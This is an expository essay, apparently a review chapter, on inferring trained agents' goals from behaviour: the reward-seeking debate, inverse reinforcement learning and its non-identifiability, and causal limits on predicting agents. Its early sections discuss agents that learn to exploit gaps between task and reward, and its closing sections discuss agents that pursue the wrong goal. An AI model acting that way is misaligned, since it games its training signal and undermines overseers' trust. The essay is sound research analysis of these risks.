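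Turner's claim is about reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that get a lot of reward and reliably choose reward without completing their task over completing their task without reward. They don't have to represent reward explicitly. Turner does not expect training to produce agents motivated mainly by reward.

He imagines a person pressing a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the rubbish being put away, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its weights. But if thoughts about the button never contributed to its earlier successes, training has not strengthened them, and the robot has no evident motive to seize the button. If it cares about rubbish being put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might make the robot care only about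 the button.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get high reward without producing agents that want reward, because it selects equally strongly for everything that always goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that mainly want to spread their genes. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions, such as trying every action, that a learner in the real world can't meet.

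This reasoning resembles blocking. If a concern with rubbish already earns the robot all the available reward, little error remains to teach it to care about the button. As with blocking, the argument holds only while doing the task and getting the reward coincide in training. If the person sometimes presses the button for a bin that merely looks full, a robot that considers what earns a press will earn more reward than one that considers only rubbish, and training will favour it.

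Soon after the essay appeared, critics argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of its situation will tend to get more reward by working out what earns reward than by trying to complete the task. Defenders replied that an agent may settle early on trying to complete the task and never explore the alternative. The outcome depends on how often and how early task and reward diverge, and on whether the agent ever tries the behaviour that exploits the difference. The essay's general argument does not determine any of these.

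*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Asking what earns reward helps with every task, unlike a narrower habit such as putting rubbish away. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very improbable at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. Turner had conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking across all of them. The toy model supports that reasoning, but it can't show how diverse real training would have to be.

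Others object that the essay's scope is too narrow. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is most convincing for agents that choose actions by comparing predicted future rewards. Such an agent uses an estimate of reward when it acts, so reward does more than shape its weights. But the estimate may be wrong in new situations, and the agent would then follow the estimate rather than the actual reward.

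Turner also relies on human examples, such as a person who eats pizza with friends and comes to value the friends and the pizza rather than the reward in their brain. These examples are limited evidence about networks because human desires, like the behaviour of the Brelands' raccoons, depend on inherited dispositions as well as on reward during a lifetime. People's reluctance to seek reward for its own sake may therefore not come from learning by reward at all.

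Language models create a further complication because they have read about reward before their training by reward begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed this complication. He had suggested that an agent would learn to value other things before it could learn to value reward, but he has since withdrawn that argument. Testing such a model is also difficult. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question touching on reward with long speculation about what its testers wanted it to think, so its answers could be interpreted in almost any way.

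The essay's more modest claim holds up much better than its prediction about motives. Reward changes a policy's weights, but nothing in that process guarantees that the policy will pursue reward. The agents in CoinRun and the colour mazes never observed their rewards and could not tamper with them, so asking whether they wanted reward itself does not help predict their behaviour.

### From training history to predictions

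Conditioning research helps more with predicting what a network will learn to respond to than with identifying its motives. Blocking is a reason to doubt that an agent values everything that regularly accompanied its reward, and it suggests experiments that vary only the order of training.

CoinRun would suit such an experiment. One group of agents could train first with the coin in random places and then with the coin always at the right-hand end. Another group could train first with a reward for reaching the end and no coin in the level, then with a coin there as well. Both groups would finish training on the same levels with the same reward. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts that the first group will still look for coins placed away from the end, because the coin already predicts the reward when the end of the level becomes a reliable signal. The second group should ignore those coins,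 even though a coin accompanied every reward in its second stage.

The prediction could fail because a network's weights can keep drifting while its reward stays high, whereas in the model nothing changes once the error reaches zero. If running right is easier for the network than looking for coins, the first group could gradually stop seeking coins during the second stage without losing any reward. Researchers could check for this by testing copies of the agents with misplaced coins at several points during that stage.

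If the first group kept going to the coins, its history would explain why coins attract it more than the end wall does. The result would still fit both an agent that predicts which moves will lead to a coin and one that steps towards anything resembling a coin.

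## Can a goal be computed from behaviour, and is the answer unique?

The researchers who studied CoinRun and the colour mazes thought of candidate goals themselves, then checked which ones fitted the agents' behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning instead computes a reward function that would explain the behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a policy from a reward function. The computed reward function describes a behavioural goal, so it can differ from the one used in training. For a CoinRun agent that always runs right, it might give points for reaching the end of the level and none for the coin.

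Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that succeed in a particular domain. They also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does, just as "go to the lamp" is shorter than a list of moves.

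### How the calculation works

The analyst starts with a model of the environment, which lists the states, the actions and where each action leads. The model also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The analyst adds the observed behaviour and an assumption about how the agent chooses, then searches for a reward function that would make such an agent behave this way.

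Ng and Russell assumed that the agent always takes the best action. Suppose an agent in the corridor steps right from every square and then stays on square 7, where the food is. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent get 1 point for every step on which it arrives at square 7 or stays there. Staying on square 7 forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points.

The lamp now hangs over square 5, and we want to know what it is worth to the agent. If the agent gets r points for each step under the lamp, staying there forever is worth 10r. Walking on to the food is worth 9, because the agent gets nothing on square 6 and the food's 10 points come one step late. The agent walks on, so r can be at most 0.9.

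Every action that the agent could have taken but didn't gives an inequality like this one. Ng and Russell proved that a reward function makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it satisfies all of them:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R is the vector of rewards for each state. P_π is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, P_a is the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total reward from each state onward under the observed policy, discounted by γ at each step.

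The inequalities hold whether a lamp is worth 0, 0.3 or 0.9, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. Their rule favours rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin, and it penalises large rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rules heuristics. The rules produce a single answer, but the agent's behaviour fits the other solutions equally well.

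### Allowing for imperfect choices

Few agents choose perfectly, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an agent chooses between whole paths by the Boltzmann formula. A path's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the analyst has to find the weights. Many probability distributions over paths would match the observed features on average. They used the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path more than the features require.

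The search compares observed and predicted features. Suppose two routes differ only by one left turn, and drivers take the route with the turn on 12% of trips. With a weight of 0 for left turns, the model predicts them on 50% of trips, so the search lowers the weight. At −2 the model predicts 12%, and the search stops.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the actual route's distance on 52.98% of the test trips, compared with 43.12% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

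This is good evidence that the computed weights help predict new trips in the same city. But the researchers gave the model each trip's origin and destination. The destination is what most people would call the driver's goal, so the calculation supplied only the trade-offs between routes.

The answer also depends on how we assume people choose. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. If drivers compare whole routes, each route should get a third of the trips. If they choose one road at a time according to the best route it leads to, the separate route should get half the trips and the other two a quarter each. When the observed shares are a half and two quarters, both assumptions fit the data perfectly, but the second gives all three routes the same score, while the first gives the separate route an extra 0.69, the natural logarithm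 of 2.

### Why the answer is not unique

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the agent gets the constant whatever it does. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number only changes the units. If the agent's choices are noisy, a zero reward would make it choose at random, so choosing A 88% of the time is evidence against that reward. Rescaling the rewards still leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged if the analyst also adjusts β, the reliability coefficient in the Boltzmann formula, to compensate.

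Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices can't affect.

In the corridor, let the food square have a potential of 10 and every other square 0. Entering the food square now gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 points, staying there gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving gives −10. An agent that enters and stays still gets 10 in total. An agent that enters and leaves on the next step gets 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, as before. The first reward function seems to describe an agent whose goal is to be at the food, and the second an agent whose goal is to arrive there and avoid leaving, but both lead to the same behaviour.

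Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* exactly how much ambiguity remains under the usual assumptions about how agents choose. For Boltzmann-rational agents and a related maximum-entropy model, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping and by a change that moves reward between an action's possible results without altering the action's average reward.

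Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the original environment, so a reward function computed from a noisy agent's complete policy ranks all policies there correctly. A perfect agent's behaviour usually reveals less. Suppose three options have scores of 3, 2 and 0. A perfect agent always takes the first, which leaves the order of the other two unknown. A noisy agent with β at 1 takes them about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time, which reveals the whole order and the gaps between the scores.

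Recent papers have extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for a broader class of environments, including ones with continuous states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model of how the agent chooses actions, not from a weakness in a particular algorithm. If two reward functions give the data the same probability, no amount of that data can distinguish them.

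Analysts can force a unique answer by adding a normalisation, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does to select one reward function from each equivalent set. In the corridor, requiring that staying put always earns a reward of 0 would select the version that gives +10 for arriving and −10 for leaving. This choice is convenient for calculation but provides no new information about whether the agent values arriving or being there.

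*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) restates a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy under the maximum-entropy model. In its simplest form, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the action's probability. If an agent steps right 88% of the time and left otherwise, the rewards are about −0.13 and −2.13. An analyst can write down such rewards for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even one that looks aimless. Finding a reward function that fits is therefore no evidence of a goal unless the analyst has limited the candidates in advance. The taxi model was more informative because it had only 22 features to explain thousands of routes.

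### Choosing new environments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational differences, such as rescaling or adding a constant, do not affect behaviour in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental differences have no effect in the environments observed so far, but a new environment could expose them.

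In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or also a square y that lies on some of those paths. By moving the walls, an experimenter finds that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. So the agent must value y, and the distances show roughly how much.

The same approach narrows the range of possible rewards for the lamp in the corridor. The agent walked past the lamp when the food was two steps further on, so the lamp's reward is at most 0.9 a step. Suppose an experimenter adds a detour that puts the food eight steps from the lamp. Going to the food is now worth 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.8. If the agent stays under the lamp, the lamp's reward must be at least 0.48 a step. Detours of other lengths would narrow the range further.

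Amin and Singh can remove all the experimental ambiguity, to any desired precision, if they have complete control over where actions lead. Their algorithm first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. It then offers a choice between staying in another state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the other state scores 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each choice halves the range of possible scores, so seven choices locate a score to within 0.01. The experimenter can test all the states in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

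Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best combination of a single maze and a selection rule got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5 points. Amin and Singh instead chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and found this effective for recovering the rewards.

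This success depends on the agent behaving optimally in every environment and keeping the same reward function throughout. Amin and Singh also consider only rewards that depend on the agent's current state. This excludes the version of the corridor in which the agent gains points for entering the food square and loses them for leaving. That version would produce the same behaviour as the original however the experimenter moved the walls, because the added gains and losses cancel along any path.

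### Using a computed reward somewhere else

A reward function computed without observations from several environments is not guaranteed to be useful in a new one. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the discount factor, or in where actions lead, can turn a reward function that fitted perfectly into one that is as wrong as possible.

In the corridor, for example, giving square 1 a potential of 1,000 and every other square 0 changes none of the agent's choices when γ is 0.9. But if an engineer then trains a new agent on the same reward function with γ at 0.89, the additions no longer cancel completely. The remainder is equivalent to a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for every step on which the agent arrives at or stays on square 1. The food is worth only 1 point, so the new agent would head for square 1 instead of the food.

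A change in where actions lead can cause a similar problem. If a step right from square 4 always leads to square 5, a reward of a million points for stepping right from 4 and landing on 3 has no effect. But if the floor is slippery and a step right sometimes sends the agent back to 3, that reward would outweigh everything else.

These are worst cases, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards would probably not return either example. The proofs rule out a guarantee of transfer but don't show that transfer usually fails. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer, even if they leave part of the reward function undetermined.

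Researchers can also settle for less than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents that respond to one another and looks for rewards that lead to approximately the same best responses as the true rewards. Even this can be impossible if the analyst sees the agents follow only one fixed pair of policies.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods assume we know how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

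The difficulty already appears in a single choice between two options. If an agent chooses A over B 88% of the time, the Boltzmann formula requires only that β multiplied by the difference in score be about 2:

| Rationality β | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of choosing A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | The agent prefers A and makes some mistakes |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | The agent prefers A by less but chooses more reliably |
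| −1 | −2 | 88% | The agent prefers B but usually picks the worse option |

Collecting more choices of this kind does not help tell the three agents apart. The second agent has half the first agent's scores and twice its β, and the third has the negatives of the first agent's scores and β, so all three choose between any options with the same probabilities. Researchers normally require β to be positive, which excludes the third agent, but that requirement does not come from the data.

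Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. We can explain a lamp-seeking agent as one that wants to avoid lamps by assuming a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Observing the agent in new environments can't rule this out, because a planner can specify the agent's mistakes there too. Without further assumptions, someone who acts on an inferred reward function can't rule out losing at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

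One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest, since the planner that systematically defeats its own goal seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function makes that program produce the policy too, so an explanation can't be much simpler than the policy itself.

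But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the observed policy, which means the agent wants nothing. Another gives a point for every action the policy takes and has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which means the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Both need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so no sensible explanation can be much simpler.

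Reversing a sensible explanation is also easy. If the program picks the highest-scoring plan, we can make it pick the lowest-scoring one and reverse the sign of every reward. The behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long, but the stated goal is the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that explanations people would find reasonable are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They base this on human psychology, where a full account of a person's biases would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a small maze agent, whose real goal and planning method might be simple. A preference for simplicity might then not favour the absurd explanations, but it still might not exclude them.

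The argument also depends on what counts as "about as long". One common way of weighing explanations by simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. An absurd explanation that needed even a few more instructions than a sensible one would then be much less likely. However, the extra length depends on the programming language, and no experiment on the agent can determine which language is right.

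### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Analysts might accept a rough model of how the agent chooses if a small error in the model caused only a small error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate had already noted in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models are wrong in most applications. In that paper and the 2024 one, they worked out which errors are harmless:

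| The analyst assumes | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always chooses optimally | None | None |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | A wrong positive value of β | Any error, if the agent tries every action and takes the best one most often |

The second row is encouraging because researchers often can't measure β but may have good reason to think an agent usually takes the best action. The formula can be wrong about how often the agent makes each mistake and still identify the best policy. This guarantee no longer applies if the agent's most frequent action in even one state is not the best one.

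The guarantee also depends on the analyst having the right discount factor and knowing where actions lead. Skalse and Abate find that small errors in either can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. In the corridor, the potential of 1,000 on square 1 has the same effect if the analyst uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the observed agent's is 0.89.

### Which assumptions suit a network?

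Armstrong and Mindermann did not think their result made the problem hopeless. They pointed out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They hoped that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

Networks are easier to study than people in several ways. Researchers who build a simulated maze know where each action leads. They can put a network with frozen weights into any state and read the probability of every action, so they don't have to estimate its policy from a few recorded paths. They also know the discount factor used in training, although the finished policy may behave as if it used a different one.

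It is also reasonable to assume that β is positive. The sign doesn't affect predictions of what the same frozen network will do, because an agent that seeks A behaves identically to one that seeks B but chooses against its own goal. It does affect predictions of what the network would do if it became better at pursuing its goal, since the first agent would then choose A more often and the second would choose B. Training by reward tends to produce effective behaviour, so it would be strange for it to produce an agent that defeats its own goal in every situation. This is a good reason to assume that β is positive, but it comes from what we know about training and not from the agent's choices.

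Researchers should treat the Boltzmann formula as a hypothesis to test, as Brown and Young did. Their success supports using scores for coloured objects in mazes, where they could list the options, but even listing the options is difficult for a language model.

Assumptions about the form of the reward function need more care. The 2025 paper on sparsity and rank priors narrows the candidates by favouring rewards that are zero almost everywhere or that combine a few simple patterns. This suits a maze with one valuable object. But in CoinRun, a reward for touching the tall wall is as sparse as a reward for touching the coin, so assuming sparsity would not have helped to tell them apart.

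Looking at how the agent makes its decisions could provide the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want him to win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, which differ in her beliefs as well as her goals. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, provided we had correctly identified what its variables stood for.

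The hardest assumption to defend for a network is that its goal stays the same in every environment. Amin and Singh need this assumption to combine their experiments, but after a distribution shift it is often what is in doubt. For example, the corridor agent goes to the lamp when the lamp is on its right and to the food otherwise. It starts on square 4. With the food on 5 and the lamp on 7, it walks past the food to the lamp, so the food can be worth at most 0.9 times as much as the lamp. With the lamp on 3 and the food on 1, it walks past the lamp to the food, so the lamp can be worth at most 0.9 times as much as the food. If empty squares give no reward, the only rewards that satisfy both conditions are zero for both the lamp and the food.

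An analyst who gets this result knows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. The agent may have changed goals, made a mistake or misjudged where the objects were. A method that allows for noise could hide the conflict. If each arrangement is run equally often, the agent reaches the lamp half the time, so the method would give lamp and food the same score and treat the agent's choices as random. Fitting each arrangement separately would reveal two strong and opposite preferences, but the analyst would first have to suspect that the lamp's direction mattered.

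## If the goal were known, would behaviour in a new environment follow from it?

An agent's behaviour usually fits several reward functions, but even an observer who knew the right one might not be able to predict what the agent would do in a new environment. If a medical program is trying to cure as many patients as possible, its choices in a new hospital still depend on what it expects each treatment to do there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an observer could predict such choices from the program's record in training. They assume that the observer knows the goal, that the program always takes the action it expects to serve this goal best, and that it correctly predicted the effects of its actions in training. Under these assumptions, the observer often still can't rule out any of the actions available to the program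 in the new environment.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of rules for how each variable gets its value from others. In a model of a patient, one rule might set blood pressure based on age, and another might set recovery based on age, blood pressure and treatment. An intervention replaces one rule from outside. If a drug holds everyone's blood pressure at the same level, age no longer affects blood pressure, but the rule for recovery stays the same.

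Patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure may differ from other patients in ways that also affect how well they recover, so their outcomes may not predict those of people whose pressure a drug has changed.

Bellot and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which may differ from the true one. They claim only that such a model describes the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains one. They call an agent grounded if its model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of each of its actions in the training environment. A grounded agent can still be wrong about interventions that never happened in training.

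### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, a program chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which the program can't tell apart. In the new environment, patients take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatment works for each kind of patient in training, and which would work in the new environment according to two causal models.

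| Kind of patient | Natural blood pressure | Works in training | Works at fixed pressure 1, first model | Works at fixed pressure 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| Share cured by A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Share cured by B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training results perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A program with the first model would give the new patients B, and one with the second would give them A.

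The observer does know something about the new patients, because fixing the pressure at 1 changes nothing for kinds 1 and 4, who make up 40% of the total. B works for all of them (40% of all patients) and A works for half of them (20% of all patients). The training results don't limit what the program might predict for the other 60%.

In the worst case for B, the program predicts that B will cure none of them and A will cure all of them. B's expected advantage over A is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, as in the second model. In the worst case for A, the program predicts the reverse, and B's expected advantage is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = +0.8. B's expected advantage could therefore be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. Since this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The training record does narrow the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to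 +1.

### When an observer can rule out a treatment

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after an intervention of this kind. The condition is simplest if the program has no other information about the patient and the treatment does not affect blood pressure. Let p be the share of training patients whose pressure was naturally 1, and let r_A and r_B be the shares of those patients whom A and B cured. The observer can rule out A if

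p r_B − [p r_A + (1 − p)] > 0

The first term is the worst case for B, and the bracket is the best case for A. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.4 − [0.2 + 0.6] = −0.4. If 80% of the training patients had a pressure of 1, with the same cure rates, the left-hand side would be 0.8 − [0.4 + 0.2] = 0.2, and every grounded program would choose B. If 50% or fewer had that pressure, the observer could never rule out either treatment, even if B had cured everyone with that pressure and A had cured none of them. Behaviour is easier to predict in situations that were common in training, because imposing them on everyone changes little for most cases.

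CoinRun is at the other extreme. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so p is 0 for any other position and the formula gives −1, the lowest possible value. Even an observer who knew that the agent was trying to maximise its score could not prove from its training behaviour that it would go to a coin placed elsewhere.

Records from several training environments can narrow the range. Suppose the new drug fixes both blood pressure and heart rate, and the program has also trained on patients whose heart rate alone was fixed. For each treatment, the observer can use whichever record gives the tighter limit. But if the program learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the observer can't rule out anything from the training records.

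Assumptions about causes can also help. The two models make different predictions because hidden differences between patients may affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. If the program and the observer could assume no such differences existed, the cure rates at pressure 1 would apply to everyone, and the program would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker assumptions of this kind also narrow the range.

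These limits cover every causal model that fits the training data, however contrived. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about proxies, they don't account for inductive bias, which might make a real network much more likely to learn one model than another.

### Fairness and harm

Some questions about an agent's beliefs concern what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair to a person if its expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of the patients in one group. The agent might believe that it would have cured none of them, or all of them, had they belonged to the other group, so the difference could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes zero and has a width of 1. An observer can therefore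 never conclude that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

The paper similarly defines a treatment as harming a patient who would have done better with the alternative. A and B each cure a third of the patients with a natural pressure of 0. If they cure the same third, choosing B over A harms none of these patients, but if they cure different thirds, it harms one in three. Both possibilities fit the record, because no patient receives both treatments. The paper's introduction claims that an observer can't infer perceived harm from behaviour, but its theorem is weaker, since it still lets the observer narrow the range of possible values. The theorem's general formula also seems to contain an error, because it gives a harm of 1 for two treatments that always work, whereas the paper's definition gives 0.

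### Recovering a model from an agent's successes

An observer can learn much more by seeing the program respond to more interventions. Suppose we tell it that a share q of its patients will have their pressure fixed at 1 and the rest at 0. In the first model, A cures 60% of patients at pressure 0 and B cures 40%, so a program with this model will switch from A to B when q rises above 25%. In the second, the treatments are equally good at pressure 0 and A is better at pressure 1, so a program with that model will never prefer B.

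*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) bases a proof on this kind of search. In almost all environments, if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of interventions on its environment, the points at which its choice changes determine a causal model of everything that affects its score. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximately right but may miss weak causal links. For example, a doctor who makes good decisions on a new ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment must know how that treatment affects the relevant diseases.

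The proof requires the observer to know the agent's goal. It also covers only decisions, such as labelling an image, that do not change the conditions the score depends on. According to Friedl and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan have since partly removed the second restriction.

In a second theorem, the agent's instructions vary and the environment stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that receive a goal as part of their input. Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, so a step right from square 4 succeeds only 70% of the time. We instruct the agent to attempt this step 50 times and to bet on the number of successes with its first action. One action commits it to at most k successes, and another commits it to more than k. A competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 34 and on "at most k" when k is 35. From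 this switch we can estimate the probability as 35/50, or 0.7, without watching the agent take a step from square 4.

Their theorem limits the error of such estimates:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability, and n is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence, which is 101 for 50 attempts. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. The error is at most about 0.065 when δ is 0 and at most about 0.092 when δ is 0.5. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from these agents' choices.

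The theorem assumes that the agent's choices are not random and that it can observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires δ to be below 0.5. A limit like this is needed because an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin between the two bets and still have at least half the best possible chance of success.

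The agent also has to do reasonably well at every goal in the test, which is hard for a trained network. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Yet the recovered model had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

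Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average performance that helps explain this result. If an agent falls 5% short of the best possible chance on a bet with odds of 75 to 25, it must choose the wrong side 7.5% of the time. At odds of 55 to 45, the same shortfall allows it to choose the wrong side 27.5% of the time. An imperfect agent's choices are therefore informative when the two sides' odds differ clearly, but much less so when they are close. Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of how every action changes the probabilities does not determine what would have happened under a different action, which is the difficulty with harm and fairness.

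These theorems assume that the agent succeeds across many conditions or goals, so they do not remove the limits that Bellot and colleagues found. Whether the agent will succeed in a new environment is often what we want to predict. If we knew the agent's goal, knew that it would succeed and understood the environment ourselves, we could work out its behaviour without recovering its model. The theorems are more useful when the agent understands the environment better than we do. As Nayebi points out, an agent need not represent distinctions that its goals never test, such as the one between the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

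### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent knows what has changed and recalculates the best action. But if the program's weights are frozen and nothing in its input reveals the second drug, it will treat the new patients as it treated similar-looking patients in training, and the observer can predict its choices from the record. The difference between the two causal models matters only if the program can detect the change, for example from a line in the patient's notes.

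Grounding is a stronger condition than a perfect score. The CoinRun agent did very well in training, but if Trinh and colleagues are right, the part of the network that chose its moves had no information about the coin, so the agent could hardly have had correct expectations about it. The observer's data must also include every action, but the corridor agent only steps right, so its record doesn't show what happens when it steps left.

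Bellot and colleagues relax grounding by letting the program's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. The worst case for B then falls from −0.4 to about −0.55, and for A from −0.8 to about −0.88. They relax optimality by assuming that the agent reliably avoids an action only if the alternative is better by some margin. With a margin of 0.25, the advantage of 0.2 in the example with 80% of patients would no longer rule out A.

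The recovery theorems apply less widely. The agents in CoinRun and the colour mazes receive no instructions, so nobody could offer them the bets that the second theorem requires. Language models do receive instructions, but an experiment with 20 states is weak evidence about how well the method would work for them. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

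### When the goal is unknown too

Inverse reinforcement learning requires a model of the environment to infer the goal. The recovery theorems can derive that model, but only if the goal is already known, so an observer who has only the policy can use neither method.

Suppose the corridor agent walks to the lamp on square 5 although the food is on square 1. It may want to reach the lamp, or it may want food and expect to find it under the lamp. That expectation was correct throughout training, so grounding does not exclude it. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if the agent can learn from finding no food under the lamp.

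Bellot and colleagues consider a program whose goal is based on its own measure of health. They assume that this measure counts at least 90% of the patients who recovered in training as healthy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. The worst cases are then at least −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If the program's goal is unconnected to recovery, both fall to −1 and the observer can infer nothing. Friedl and colleagues say this approach works only for proxies that stay correlated with the true score after the shift. In this example, however, the calculation uses only the correlation in training and the fact that fixing the pressure at 1 changes nothing for patients who already had that pressure.

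Friedl and colleagues allow the learned goal to differ completely from the intended one. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition, as they are for the food and the lamp in the corridor. They prove that if a training method could produce any one of the agents that are optimal in such an environment, it could produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

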